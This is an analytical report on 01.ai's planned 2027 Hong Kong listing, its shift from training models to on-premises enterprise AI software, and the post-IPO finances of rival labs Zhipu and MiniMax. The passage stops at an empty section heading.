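# 01.ai and China's AI model labs on the way to the stock market

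## 01.ai's listing plan and the companies it is compared with

01.ai (零一万物) is an artificial intelligence company founded in Beijing in 2023 by Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google's China business. It first trained its own large AI models, the Yi series, but has since stopped. It now adapts models published by other Chinese companies and sells software that connects them to a client's data. Zhipu and MiniMax, two start-ups that the press once grouped with 01.ai, still train models and listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Others are preparing to list, and 01.ai wants to list too.

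Lee set out the plan in July 2026 in an interview with Bloomberg at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. 01.ai was raising a pre-IPO round, a private sale of shares shortly before a company's initial public offering (IPO), and planned to list in Hong Kong in 2027. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, quoted the timing as "2027, after the fiscal year-end", and 01.ai's fiscal year ends in December. Lee expected the round to close around the time 01.ai publishes its first annual results, according to The Next Web's *Kai-Fu Lee stopped building AI models and started selling enterprise data infrastructure* (2026). The 2026 accounts will therefore probably come out early in 2027, with the round closing around then and the listing following later in the year. Before listing, 01.ai also has to finish unwinding its offshore holding structure, in which a foreign company owns or controls the Chinese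 business.

The date is a fairly loose target. In a speech for the company's third anniversary, Lee had already told staff that the goal was to file for a listing in 2027. 虎嗅网's *零一万物三周年内部讲话* (2026), a report on the Chinese business site Huxiu, made the speech public in May. A company that files late in the year may not trade until the next one, so 01.ai could meet the filing goal and still have no listed shares at the end of 2027. Semafor's *Chinese startup founded by AI pioneer eyes potential IPO* (2026) also calls the IPO "potential".

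Lee did not say how much 01.ai aimed to raise or name any prospective investors. He described the use of the listing proceeds only in general terms. The Hong Kong Economic Journal's *IPO丨AI六小虎零一萬物謀明年香港上市* mentions research and the costly infrastructure behind AI services. None of these accounts of the interview gives a current valuation for the company, which had about 240 employees at the time.

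### Earlier funding and the Hangzhou investment

01.ai's last publicly reported valuation, $1 billion, is three years old. Osawa and Yang, writing for The Information, reported in 2023 that the company had just raised money at that valuation. The round closed in November, and its investors included the cloud unit of Alibaba, the e-commerce group that also develops the Qwen models. The following May, Lee told Fortune (2024) that 01.ai was a few weeks from closing the second part of a $250 million "pre-Series A" round and would look for investors in a Series A, usually the first large venture capital round, by the end of the year. In August 2024 the Chinese outlet 36Kr reported a new round of "hundreds of millions of dollars". Pandaily's *Kai-Fu Lee's AI Startup, 01.AI, Completes Financing Round* relayed the report and described the backers as an international strategic investor, Southeast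 Asian financial groups and several other institutions.

These details are hard to reconcile. The August money may have been the Series A, a late second part of the earlier round, or some of each. 智东西's *融资数亿元，零一万物要搬去DeepSeek大本营了* (2026), from a Chinese technology outlet, cites a company-records service that counts three completed rounds, and notes that the November 2023 and August 2024 rounds became known through press reports, not announcements from 01.ai. Anyone pricing the pre-IPO round therefore starts from a 2023 figure, set when investors were buying into a company that meant to compete at the front of model training. Lee's forecasts from that period also call for some caution. In May 2024 he told Fortune that 01.ai was nearing profitability, but in the anniversary speech two years later he still described becoming China's first profitable company of the new AI generation as a goal.

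On 28 October 2026, 01.ai signed an agreement with the city of Hangzhou and its Linping district, which it announced two days later. City and district state investors will put in a combined "several hundred million yuan", according to TechNode's *Kai-Fu Lee's 01.AI secures Hangzhou state investment* (2026) and the Chinese press. 01.ai will move its headquarters from Beijing to Linping and build a base there for helping businesses adopt AI. At roughly seven yuan to the dollar, the investment is probably between $30 million and $130 million, less than the reported 2024 round. Even 金融界's *杭州国资数亿元入局，李开复的零一万物加速冲刺IPO* (2026), a commentary that is favourable to the company throughout, says the amount is not very large. The reports don't give the exact sum or the size of the stake, so they can't be used to calculate a valuation.

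The coverage does not say whether Hangzhou's investment is part of the pre-IPO round that Lee described in July. *杭州国资入股李开复创办的零一万物* (毛, 2026), a short item in the STAR Market Daily, places 01.ai in a key period of pre-IPO preparation, and 金融界 uses similar words. *零一万物获杭州国资数亿元投资 总部将落地杭州* (赵, 2026) calls the investment only "this round of financing", and TechNode does not mention a pre-IPO round. Lee's timetable fits either possibility, since a round that closes in early 2027 can take in money the previous October. A prospectus should settle the question if 01.ai files one, because listing applicants in Hong Kong are expected to disclose the terms of their pre-IPO investments. Until then, it seems safest to treat Hangzhou's investment as agreed and the pre-IPO round as still open.

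The deal is also weaker evidence of 01.ai's value than a purely financial investment would be, because Hangzhou and Linping get more than shares. Linping is a manufacturing district with 30 listed companies, and it wants AI suppliers close to its factories. In *零一万物落地临平，一场“万物生长”的开始*, published on the city's news site, 颉 and 周 (2026) wrote that the two sides might set up a joint fund to invest in related companies in the district. A week later, in *“牵手”零一万物总部项目 临平走出AI产业融合新路径*, 涂, 刘 and 胡 (2026) reported the fund as settled and added that Linping would use 01.ai as its "core large model" to attract other firms. That description doesn't fit 01.ai's current business well, and local officials appear to be presenting the company partly as what it used to be. Its public platform stopped offering model trials and API access (a way for customers' software to call a model over the internet) in September,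 according to TechNode, and its work for business clients consists of customising other developers' models.

Lee's most recent public comments are in *李开复的AI新战场，为何是杭州？* (张, 2026), a report dated 8 November. 01.ai still aims to list in 2027. Lee praised Hangzhou as the only city to produce a complete plan within a month, and said that if 01.ai was to list next year, it needed a city that understood and supported it.

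### The other companies

Six other companies come up again and again beside 01.ai.

Zhipu, also known as Z.ai and formally named Knowledge Atlas Technology, makes the GLM models. The Beijing Municipal Government's *'Global LLM First–Mover' Goes to Beijing* (2026) calls it the world's first listed company whose core business is general-purpose foundation models. MiniMax, a rival developer, listed on the same exchange in the same month.

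Moonshot makes the Kimi chatbot and the K3 model. It reportedly submitted a confidential application to list in Hong Kong at the start of September, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI reportedly submits confidential Hong Kong IPO filing* (2026). By October it was aiming to list in early 2027, according to Euronews' *Moonshot AI eyes Hong Kong IPO in early 2027* (2026).

DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, belongs to the same group of AI labs as Moonshot but started differently. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, runs a quantitative hedge fund, and DeepSeek took no outside money until June 2026. Fortune (2026) reported in July that DeepSeek was aiming to list on the STAR Market, the Shanghai Stock Exchange's board for technology companies, in the second quarter of 2027 at the earliest. The same week, The Standard described the plan only as "early deliberations".

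StepFun also still trains general models. *StepFun to Raise Nearly USD2.5 Billion* (Lv, 2026) cites a source who said the company had dismantled its offshore structure by May, and in July The Standard expected it to file in Hong Kong soon. The two companies that have stopped training general models are 01.ai and Baichuan, whose founder, Wang Xiaochuan, gave them up for medical AI after DeepSeek's rise.

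Reporters usually count six of these companies as "AI Tigers", but they disagree on which six. Chinese accounts such as 张's and 虎嗅网's *李开复为零一万物讲新故事* (2026) list Zhipu, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun, Baichuan and 01.ai. The Next Web and the Hong Kong Economic Journal replace Baichuan with DeepSeek. The press coined the label, and it has no official membership. The lists probably differ because the first described start-ups funded by venture capital, which DeepSeek was not, and later writers updated it after DeepSeek became the best known of them all and Baichuan moved into medicine. The Standard wrote in July that all six Tigers had listed or were preparing to, but it named DeepSeek and not Baichuan, so its article doesn't support that claim for the list that includes Baichuan.

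A sceptical Huxiu article from July reports that Lee has asked people to stop calling 01.ai one of the six tigers. Its headline uses "leopard" instead, an animal whose Chinese name contains the word for money.

Two of the seven companies have listed so far:

| Company | Still trains foundation models? | Listing status, as last reported | Exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| 01.ai | No; adapts other developers' models | Aims for 2027 | Hong Kong |
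| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Yes | Listed January 2026 | Hong Kong |
| MiniMax | Yes | Listed January 2026 | Hong Kong |
| Moonshot | Yes | Confidential filing reported September 2026; aims for early 2027 | Hong Kong |
| DeepSeek | Yes | Aims for the second quarter of 2027 at the earliest | Shanghai (STAR Market) |
| StepFun | Yes | Preparing to file as of July 2026 | Hong Kong |
| Baichuan | No general-purpose models; works on medical AI | Unlisted | – |

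### Models, infrastructure and revenue

A foundation model is a large general-purpose AI model on which developers build other products, and a frontier model is one near the best available. Building a foundation model begins with pre-training, usually the most expensive stage, in which the model learns from very large amounts of data. Fine-tuning comes afterwards and costs far less. In this stage, a developer adjusts a finished model for a particular job with a smaller set of examples. 01.ai has stopped building foundation models but still fine-tunes them. It can do so because DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, adapt and run.

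People use "infrastructure" for at least three things when they talk about 01.ai. When Lee says that the company has moved into enterprise AI infrastructure, he means software. A large organisation keeps its sales records, contracts and production figures in separate systems, with different rules about who may see what. The software links those data, permissions and working procedures, so that a manager can ask an AI model a question and get an answer drawn from all of them. From here on, "infrastructure" means this software. The costly infrastructure on which Lee would spend part of the listing proceeds seems to be computing capacity. In January 2025, 01.ai also handed Alibaba most of its pre-training staff and its "AI infra" team, which in ordinary industry usage would be the engineers who keep model training running.

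01.ai installs its software on-premises, on the client's own machines, so that sensitive data stay in-house. It also sends forward-deployed engineers to work at the client's site, where they connect the client's systems and adapt the software to them. A model lab can sell with much less contact, because its customers call the model through an API and usually pay by usage. The fees they pay are called API revenue.

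These two ways of selling produce figures that look alike but measure different things. Suppose a manufacturer signs a contract worth 30 million yuan for software and two years of installation work. The whole 30 million counts towards order value on the day of signing. Recognised revenue, the part accounting rules allow the seller to report as earned, grows only as the seller delivers, and might come to 10 million in the first year. Now suppose a lab's regular customers pay it 10 million yuan for API use in December. The lab can recognise that money more or less at once. It may also multiply the month by twelve and announce annualised recurring revenue (ARR) of 120 million, although those customers could leave in January. Companies calculate ARR in different ways, so their figures may not be comparable. The choice of figure matters once a company's shares have a price, because investors often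 divide its market value by its yearly revenue to get a price-to-sales ratio. A company worth 1.2 billion yuan trades at ten times sales if investors use the ARR of 120 million, but at twenty times if they use recognised revenue of 60 million for the year.

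## Why 01.ai stopped training models and what it sells instead

Kai-Fu Lee argues for giving up model training because of its cost. He told Bloomberg in July 2026 that only a few companies with "essentially bottomless balance sheets" can still justify building models from scratch, The Next Web reported. According to Semafor, he traced this change to the "DeepSeek moment" of early 2025. DeepSeek had released open-weight models that came close to the best American ones and had reportedly cost far less to train. After that, a start-up that spent hundreds of millions of dollars on its own model had to find customers who would pay for it when they could download a comparable one free. Lee concluded that the money would go to companies that put the free models to practical use.

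In January 2025, Lee told the Chinese outlet LatePost that 5,000 to 10,000 "cards", the chips on which developers train models, cost $200 million to $300 million a year. Wallstreetcn's *In conversation with Kai-Fu Lee* (2025) gives the interview in translation. 01.ai's revenue for 2024 was a little over 100 million yuan, or about $14 million, so a cluster of that size would have cost roughly 14 to 21 times the company's revenue. Chinese start-ups also raised far less money than American ones and had trouble getting chips.

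Lee also believed that adding computing power was bringing smaller and smaller gains. He estimated that going from one card to ten might give the value of 9.5, but going from 100,000 to a million might give the value of only 300,000. He offered these numbers as illustrations and cited no measurements. The cost argument doesn't depend on them, because if bigger clusters keep bringing large gains, a start-up needs even more money to keep up.

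He still saw a use for very large models as "teachers", which label training examples and write synthetic data for smaller models. 01.ai couldn't afford to build one and would rely on one from a big company. He argued that someone who wants to make a great phone app doesn't have to rebuild Android first.

In March 2025 Lee told Bloomberg Television that DeepSeek was like the kernel of Windows, the core of the operating system, which most people couldn't use by itself. According to 01.ai's own transcript, he called the foundation model a commodity and said 01.ai wanted to build the rest of Windows around it. Bloomberg's *AI Pioneer Sees Handful of Models Surviving US, China Shakeout* (2025) reported that he expected three Chinese model developers to survive: DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. ByteDance could spread the cost of a model over an enormous number of users, and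 DeepSeek's founder had enough money to keep going, but 01.ai had neither advantage. Lee also said that month that investing in proprietary models had become "courageous" for start-ups in general, according to The News International.

Lee also said in the Bloomberg interview that nobody wanted to fund foundation models any more, which now looks wrong. Zhipu and MiniMax have since sold shares to the public, and 虎嗅网 put Moonshot's valuation at about 330 billion yuan in July 2026. None of the three has ByteDance's resources, but they found investors willing to cover their losses, which Lee had not expected. Those investors may still lose their money, but "only a handful" has turned out to include more start-ups than he allowed for. His reasoning is more convincing about 01.ai itself, which had little revenue and no rich parent company.

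### How 01.ai gave up training

01.ai began to pull back from training models before DeepSeek's breakthrough. In May 2024 the company was still expanding. It released Yi-Large, then its most ambitious model, and Wanzhi, a free consumer app that made spreadsheets and slides and summarised long books. Fortune compared the app to Microsoft's Copilot. 01.ai was also planning a bigger model, Yi-X-Large, but Lee told LatePost that the company dropped it that May or June because Yi-Large had turned out to be neither fast nor cheap.

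In October 2024, 01.ai released Yi-Lightning, a "mixture of experts" model, which runs only part of its network for each piece of text and so costs less to use. It was several times faster than Yi-Large, and Lee said its price was one-thirtieth that of OpenAI's GPT-4o. By then he was in talks with Alibaba or about to be. He said 01.ai decided to change course in the third quarter of that year.

In the first week of January 2025, rumours spread that 01.ai had abandoned large models and that Alibaba had bought the whole company. Lee denied the sale in a round of interviews, including one in KrASIA's *Kai-Fu Lee sets the record straight on 01.AI’s pivot*. He told LatePost that 01.ai and Alibaba Cloud had set up a joint laboratory for industry models, where the staff moving to Alibaba would work. Lee would not disclose the terms but said Alibaba was not acquiring the company's assets. 01.ai kept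 a small team for training and infrastructure.

"We will still do pre-training," Lee said in the same interview, referring to smaller, faster models. TechNode (2025) also described the January decision as ending pre-training only for trillion-parameter models. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count roughly measures its size.) But Lee said no company should cling to pre-training once its results were no better than those of open-source models. In his view, Yi-Lightning still passed that test, and 01.ai was working on a second version. If other models replaced it, the company would make "pragmatic choices".

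The condition lasted a few weeks. DeepSeek became a national topic of conversation over the Chinese New Year holiday at the end of January, and chief executives came back to work wanting to use it in their companies. On 17 March 01.ai launched a platform for them called WanZhi, the same English name as the 2024 consumer app. Lv reported in *China’s 01.AI Launches Enterprise LLM Platform for DeepSeek Deployment* that the platform combined hardware and software, with DeepSeek's models at the centre. Including hardware was a change from January, when Lee had taken some pride in selling mostly software without it.

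Lee gave no date for the end of pre-training in any of these interviews. It probably came in the first months of 2025, after the condition he had set was no longer met. 01.ai had stopped training very large models in mid-2024 because of cost and speed, and DeepSeek then removed its reason to train small ones. Lee's 2026 account leaves out the earlier decision and makes the whole change look like a response to DeepSeek, but in January 2025 he insisted that the change had no sudden cause.

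Lee also said that January that 01.ai did no work for business clients abroad. Eighteen months later, roughly half of its business came from outside China, spread over Asia, Europe and South America. He has kept his word about not seeking a buyer. 虎嗅网 stresses that when the staff moved to Alibaba, 01.ai gave up much of what Lee used to call its main defence against competitors, the combination of models, infrastructure and applications. He expected 01.ai to keep using the joint laboratory's technology, but it is unclear how much the company has received.

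01.ai closed its public model service in September 2026. It had stopped new registrations and top-ups on 10 August and gave users until 3 December to reclaim unused balances, according to 凤凰网科技, a Chinese technology news site. The company said it was concentrating on enterprise customers.

### How the software works

01.ai offers those customers a platform called Wance (万策), launched on 7 July 2026 with three applications. Boss AI is for chief executives, and the other two are for heads of sales and for investment managers. *李开复携“一号位AI”进场，企业关系型Agent帮老板改善财报* (李, 2026) describes four parts of the platform. The language model serves as the brain. An "ontology" gives the model a map of how the company's people, records and processes fit together. "Dynamic context" works like satellite navigation, tracking the company's current situation, and an operating system schedules and carries out tasks.

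The client in this example and its figures are invented. The company makes industrial pumps in three factories and employs 4,000 people. Its customers pay on delivery, so delayed orders leave it short of cash, and its chief executive usually hears about them too late.

Engineers from 01.ai spend the first weeks on site. They ask people in sales, purchasing, production and finance how an order moves through the company, and they list every system that contains information about it. The records are inconsistent across systems. One customer, a shipyard, appears under its trade name in the sales database and its registered name in the accounts, while the buyers call its order "the dock job" in the office chat.

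The engineers sort this out in the ontology, which lists the shipyard as a single customer. It also records that the shipyard's order is assigned to the second factory, that the pump housings come from a certain foundry, that the contract sets a penalty for late delivery, and that a purchasing manager named Qin deals with the foundry. The engineers then set permissions so that the chief executive can see the profit on every order, a regional sales manager can see only one region, and only the personnel department can see salaries.

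According to 张, Wance works with DeepSeek, Qwen and other leading models, and the client can choose among them. The engineers then install the chosen model on the client's own servers and fine-tune it on examples of the client's vocabulary and reports. The software looks up the relevant records for each question and passes them to the model, so the model doesn't need to be trained on the order book.

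One Monday the chief executive asks which orders could hurt this quarter's cash flow. The software checks her permissions and follows the map from unpaid orders to collect information on factories, suppliers and recent messages, which the model uses to write the answer. Three orders worth 18 million yuan are at risk, and the largest is the shipyard's. The foundry told Qin on Friday that the housings would be two weeks late, but nobody has updated the stock system. The answer links to the foundry's message and the penalty clause. The chief executive tells Qin to look for a second foundry, and the software tracks whether that happens.

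01.ai promises much the same of Boss AI. The company's press release, carried by 财经网 on the day of the launch, lists meeting notes, chat messages, sales records, customer feedback, financial data, support tickets and code submissions among the product's sources. Boss AI is supposed to use these to find problems before they show up in the accounts, rank them, name the person responsible and show its evidence. It is supposed to do this around the clock, without waiting for a question.

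The pump maker's case shows the system's weak points. If the engineers merge the records of two customers with similar names, the model will write a fluent answer about the wrong one. If the foundry phones and nobody makes a note, the software can't find what was said. And because much of the useful evidence is in employees' conversations, staff may well start having them where the software can't read them.

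Lee told Bloomberg that all of this can run on-premises, which business buyers increasingly insist on. He links this to "sovereign AI," which he told Zhang means that a company controls its own data and knowledge and is free to change models, without having to train its own.

The engineers are a large part of what the client pays for. Lee acknowledged at the launch that the products don't work out of the box and that 01.ai has to send forward-deployed engineers to set them up, according to 智东西's *零一万物掏出4款企业AI产品，订单暴增5倍，李开复：我们和Palantir不一样* (2026). He said the products suit large organisations, not small or medium-sized ones. In the invented example, the interviews, the map and the permissions would all be different at the next client. According to 虎嗅网, this is the trap that caught an earlier generation of Chinese AI companies, which took on one custom project after another, waited a long time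 for payment and had little they could resell.

Lee argues that AI has made custom work cheaper. He said at the launch that programs now write 90 per cent of 01.ai's own code, and he regards the progress in AI coding as the turning point for the whole business. If software for a single client becomes cheap to write, the old trap matters less. Such savings are plausible for the code but less obvious for the weeks of interviews with purchasing staff, and 01.ai has not published how long an installation takes or how much of one it can reuse. Even 金融界, in its very favourable commentary, says the company's long-term value depends on whether one successful project makes the next more efficient.

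### Selling to the chief executive

01.ai starts with the head of a client company. Lee calls this the "number-one-position project", after a Chinese business term for the person in charge, and gives several reasons for it. He says a general-purpose model is like a brilliant new graduate from Tsinghua University who knows nothing about the firm. IT departments tend to buy AI the way they buy accounting software, and end up with a collection of small tools that he compares to bonsai trees. Only the chief executive can make sales, finance and production share their data. *零一万物发布会直击* (钟, 2026) reports a further reason from the launch, that middle managers may not want to share data because they suspect a successful project will eliminate their jobs.

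A 2026 survey by the consultancy McKinsey, cited by 金融界, gives the diagnosis some outside support. In it, 80 per cent of companies said AI had raised individual employees' productivity, but only 6 per cent credited it with an effect of more than 5 per cent on operating profit. That leaves room for a product aimed at raising customers' profits, although the survey can't show that 01.ai's product does so.

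Lee wants larger contracts than most Chinese companies have been willing to sign. In 宋's *对话李开复* (2026), an interview for Huxiu, he rejected the usual projects worth a few hundred thousand yuan, such as a customer-service agent. He said that before software sales to Chinese businesses could take off, chief executives would have to recognize the importance of AI, companies would have to pay for results instead of choosing the lowest bid, the gains would have to be bigger and measurable, and installation would have to become much cheaper. 宋 notes that not all of these conditions have been met. That probably helps explain why so many of Lee's trips are abroad, where he finds customers more willing to pay for subscriptions.

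Lee's model for the business is Palantir, an American company that sells data and decision software to governments and large organisations. 01.ai has adopted Palantir terms such as "ontology" and "forward-deployed engineer". Lee says Palantir has nothing like Boss AI and its related products, and that 01.ai will sell in countries Palantir doesn't serve. He has ruled out the United States, where he says buyers are wary of Chinese software.

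Lee does much of the selling himself. He told 宋 that he had once met 30 chief executives in two days in Switzerland. 宋 wrote in June that he had met about a hundred in a year, Lee spoke of several hundred at the launch two weeks later, and the press release gave a total of around a thousand for him and his managers together. Asked at the launch what 01.ai would have left without him, Lee replied that he was in excellent health, that he mainly made the first contact and looked after key relationships, and that his team was winning a growing share of orders by itself, though he gave no figure for that share. 虎嗅网 is unconvinced and argues that clients buy chiefly because they trust Lee, and that the company can't easily transfer this trust to its sales staff.

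### Claims about results

The most specific result 01.ai has published comes from its own use of the new products. The company says that after it began using them, the value of its orders grew fivefold and the share of sales leads it turned into business at least doubled. These are internal figures with no starting date or baseline, and they cover a period in which the company had changed its business and its famous founder was travelling the world to meet customers. The software may have helped, but these figures are not enough to work out by how much.

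There is much less evidence from clients. 金融界 mentions large manufacturers, a leading Chinese investment firm, an international energy company and a multinational insurer, but gives no names or before-and-after figures for any of them. 01.ai also has a joint venture with the Thai conglomerate Charoen Pokphand (正大集团) to use AI in egg farming. Lee had described this kind of arrangement in January 2025, saying that the partner provides data and industry knowledge, 01.ai provides the technology, and both share the profit or loss. 宋 reports that the venture aims to improve the farms' revenue but doesn't say whether it has. Even a good result would be weaker evidence than one from an ordinary customer, because Charoen Pokphand co-owns the venture.

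### Kazakhstan

The best-documented project is in Kazakhstan, where 01.ai helped build AlemLLM, a language model for Kazakh. Officials presented it in July 2025, and Astana Hub, a technology park in the capital, released it to the public in August. Lee sits on the country's AI development council, so he advises the government while his company works on its AI projects.

Astana Hub publishes AlemLLM's specifications and test scores and credits 01.ai with "technical support". The model has 247 billion parameters, 22 billion of them active at a time. El.kz (2025), a Kazakh news site, quoted a ministry official who said it outperformed ChatGPT and Gemini in Kazakh. The published scores support the claim about ChatGPT but don't include Gemini. AlemLLM averages 0.826 on six Kazakh-language tests, against 0.776 for GPT-4o, the only ChatGPT model in the comparison and already more than a year old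 at the time.

Yi-Lightning averages 0.812 across the six tests. The Astana Times' *AlemLLM Kazakh Language Model Now Publicly Available* says that AlemLLM was built on "YuAI Lightning", which is almost certainly a garbled version of that name. If so, most of AlemLLM's skill in Kazakh was there before the customisation, which added 0.014 to the average and lowered the score on two of the tests. 01.ai's showcase abroad would also have been built on a model the company trained itself, before it gave up training. A successor would presumably have to start from another company's model, such as DeepSeek or Qwen.

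It is hard to tell how much AlemLLM is used. The government planned to connect it to eGov, its portal for public services. NITEC, the state IT company, lists it among the national models as suited to complex analysis and "intelligent government services", but gives no usage figures. Astana Hub's download page has shown as few as five downloads in a month, although agencies could also be running the packaged version that Astana Hub distributes separately.

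01.ai and local partners are also working on a national platform for AI in education. 金融界 reported in October 2026 that ten rural schools had started a pilot, with a plan to reach 500 in 2027. The report does not specify what the pupils do with the platform, who is paying for it or how the pilot will be evaluated.

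## What Zhipu and MiniMax have shown investors since listing

Lee called the foundation model a commodity in March 2025, at about the time 01.ai stopped making its own. Zhipu and MiniMax kept making theirs, and the accounts they published as listed companies for the first half of 2026 are the best evidence so far against Lee's view. Zhipu lets anyone download its GLM models, and buyers rarely pay more for a commodity that the supplier also gives away. Yet Zhipu roughly doubled the average price of its API in the first eight months of 2026, and customers' usage grew more than fortyfold.

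Zhipu and MiniMax still have losses larger than their revenue. Zhipu argues that customers come after a model improves, so a lab that stops training to save money also gives up sales that could have paid for the training.

### The January offerings and later sales

Zhipu listed on 8 January 2026 at HK$116.20 a share. According to SiliconANGLE's *Chinese startup Z.ai seeks $560M raise in Hong Kong IPO listing* (2025), Zhipu planned to sell 37.4 million shares for about $560 million. It also planned to put 70 per cent of the money into research and development, and 10 per cent each into commercial products, the partner network and working capital.

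Zhipu probably sold about 15 per cent more shares than planned. *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) shows its share capital rising by 4.3 million yuan over the half-year, which at a face value of 0.1 yuan a share makes 43 million new shares. Underwriters in Hong Kong can usually sell an extra 15 per cent when demand is strong. If they did so here, the offering raised about HK$5 billion ($640 million) before costs. By the end of June Zhipu had spent more than 93 per cent of what it received, according to 虎嗅网's *营收涨4倍、亏损20亿，智谱还没证明自己* (2026).

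On 9 July Zhipu agreed to sell 19.78 million new shares to professional investors at HK$1,588 each, and it completed the sale on 13 July. The sale raised HK$31.4 billion, or about $4 billion. That was six times as much as Zhipu raised in January, though the new shares added only 4.4 per cent to its share count.

In mid-September Zhipu told analysts that it had completed another $5 billion sale on 11 September, this time of shares and convertible bonds, according to Wallstreetcn's *智谱分析师交流会* (2026). A convertible bond is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares at a set price. On 17 September Yicai Global's *Z.AI Gains as Chinese AI Giant Raises Revenue Forecast* (2026) still described the sale as a plan, so Zhipu may only have fixed the terms on the 11th. *刚刚，智谱更新了ARR*, a user's post on the Chinese investment site 东方财富网, puts the bonds at $3 billion of the total. Zhipu's shares closed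 that day at HK$740, less than half of what the July buyers had paid. The company has said it will take no new equity investors after 30 September until it also lists in Shanghai.

MiniMax listed a day after Zhipu. Its shares were priced at HK$165, according to the newsletter asiabits in *$79 million in revenue, 236 million users, but $1.87 billion in losses*. MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) doesn't state how much the company raised or how it planned to use the money, but the amount can be estimated from the balance sheet. Shareholders' equity improved by $3.99 billion over the half-year. The conversion of early investors' preferred shares into ordinary shares at the listing accounted for $3.63 billion of that. Share-based pay added $28 million, and the period's losses subtracted $356 million. That leaves about $690 million, nearly all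 of which must have come from the offering.

MiniMax also sold shares and convertible bonds in July, and completed both sales. On the 14th it issued 35.6 million shares at HK$268, raising HK$9.5 billion. Two days later it issued HK$6.5 billion of convertible bonds that pay no interest and fall due in 2027. The two sales raised about $2 billion after costs. The new shares increased MiniMax's share count by 11 per cent, whereas Zhipu's July placing raised more than three times as much with an increase of 4.4 per cent. Bondholders can convert at HK$335 a share, but if the price stays below that, MiniMax will have to repay the HK$6.5 billion in cash next year.

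### Why the losses both shrank and grew

Both companies reported a smaller net loss but a larger adjusted net loss than in the first half of 2025. The difference comes mostly from how accounting rules treat the shares investors held before the listings. Those shares carried special rights, which could include getting their money back. The rules count such shares as debt, so the companies had to record any increase in their value as a loss, even though they paid nothing out. These losses stopped when the companies listed in January and the special shares became ordinary ones.

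The adjusted figure leaves out those paper losses, along with share-based pay and the costs of listing. Zhipu's figures are in millions of yuan and MiniMax's in millions of dollars, and rounding affects some totals:

| First half | Zhipu 2025 | Zhipu 2026 | MiniMax 2025 | MiniMax 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net loss | 2,358 | 2,072 | 402 | 358 |
| Paper losses on investors' shares | 429 | 22 | 254 | 31 |
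| Share-based pay | 159 | 86 | 7 | 28 |
| Listing costs | 18 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Adjusted net loss | 1,752 | 1,964 | 139 | 293 |

The adjusted loss better reflects what it costs to run these companies. It grew by 12.1 per cent at Zhipu and by 111.2 per cent at MiniMax, where research spending rose by $173 million. Each company's adjusted loss was about $290 million.

Even Zhipu's adjusted figure is slightly flattering, because it includes 195 million yuan of gains from companies in which Zhipu owns stakes and from other investments, up from 24 million a year earlier. Without those gains, the adjusted loss would have grown by about 22 per cent.

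For the whole of 2025, MiniMax lost $1.87 billion on revenue of $79 million. Most of that loss, too, came from changes in the value of financial instruments, according to the news report *China AI Startup MiniMax Charts Global Expansion on Strong Domestic Growth*.

### Zhipu's move from installations to API sales

Zhipu's revenue rose by 399.7 per cent to 954 million yuan in the first half of 2026, which was more than it earned in all of 2025. In the first half of 2025, most of its revenue came from on-premises installations, the kind of work 01.ai does. A year later, most came from its API, which customers pay for by subscription or by the token, a short piece of text.

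| Zhipu, first half | Revenue 2025 (million yuan) | Revenue 2026 (million yuan) | Share of revenue 2025 | Share of revenue 2026 | Gross margin 2025 | Gross margin 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| API and open platform | 29.1 | 825.2 | 15.2% | 86.5% | −0.4% | 24.6% |
| On-premises | 161.8 | 128.7 | 84.8% | 13.5% | 59.1% | 37.9% |
| Total | 190.9 | 953.9 | 100% | 100% | 50.0% | 26.4% |

Gross margin is the part of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers, which for API sales are largely computing costs. Zhipu's API margin turned positive, but its overall margin fell by almost half.

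The overall margin is the average of the two lines' margins, weighted by revenue. In 2025 the profitable on-premises work made up most of the revenue. If each line had kept its 2025 margin, the 2026 mix would have pulled the average down to 7.6 per cent, because the API line, with more than four-fifths of revenue, would have earned no gross profit. The better API margin added 21.6 percentage points, and the weaker on-premises margin subtracted 2.9. Gross profit in yuan still rose, from 95 million to 252 million.

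Programming brought in most of the new business. 虎嗅网 explains that a chatbot usually answers a question in one go, but a coding tool has the model read files, change them, run the program and try again, which uses far more tokens. Demand soon exceeded Zhipu's supply of chips. It limited its coding subscription to 500 places a day for a time, and sales rose more than fifteenfold after it lifted the limits around the start of August. When GLM-5.2 came out in June, Zhipu could handle only about a tenth of the traffic itself. Other companies served most of the rest by running the open weights, as Wallstreetcn reported from the analysts' meeting.

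Zhipu's models spread widely because their weights were free, but in June much of the demand went to its competitors as a result. Zhipu has since signed agreements with several cloud companies that will host its models and share the revenue, and it expected to start recognising that income in October. It now requires very large cloud platforms to get a commercial licence for its newest models.

The shortage slightly weakens the argument from prices, because a company that can't serve all its customers can charge more for a while, whatever it sells. The average price may also have risen because customers chose more expensive models, as 虎嗅网 points out. Zhipu said in September that computing supply no longer held back its growth in the short term, so its prices over the next few months will be better evidence.

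Zhipu's reported cost savings are also hard to reconcile with its margin. It said that the cost of processing a token had fallen by 80 per cent since the start of the year, while its average API price had risen by 101 per cent. In 2025 its API margin was 18.9 per cent, so 100 yuan of sales cost it about 81 yuan. After both changes, the same usage would bring in 201 yuan and cost 16, a margin of more than 90 per cent, but the reported margin was 24.6 per cent. Some of the improvement may have come after June, and the direct costs of API sales may include idle chips or other items that the 80 per cent figure leaves out. If the two claims mean what they seem to, the margin for the second half should be much higher.

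The on-premises figures are more relevant to 01.ai. Sales of general-purpose models for clients' own machines fell by 54.6 per cent. Zhipu said it had become more selective about this work and that some clients had moved to the API. Its enterprise agents, which carry out multi-step tasks in a client's systems, are its closest products to 01.ai's. Their revenue quadrupled to 56 million yuan, but their gross margin fell from 64.6 to 35.6 per cent because Zhipu had to spend heavily on development and delivery for clients with different needs. It expects the margin to recover as the business grows. Lee expects something similar at 01.ai, but so far Zhipu's accounts show the cost of custom work rising.

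At the end of June, Zhipu was still waiting for customers to pay 133 million yuan on invoices more than six months old. API customers pay in advance or within 60 days, so on-premises clients, who pay in stages as a project advances, probably owed much of that.

### MiniMax's developer platform

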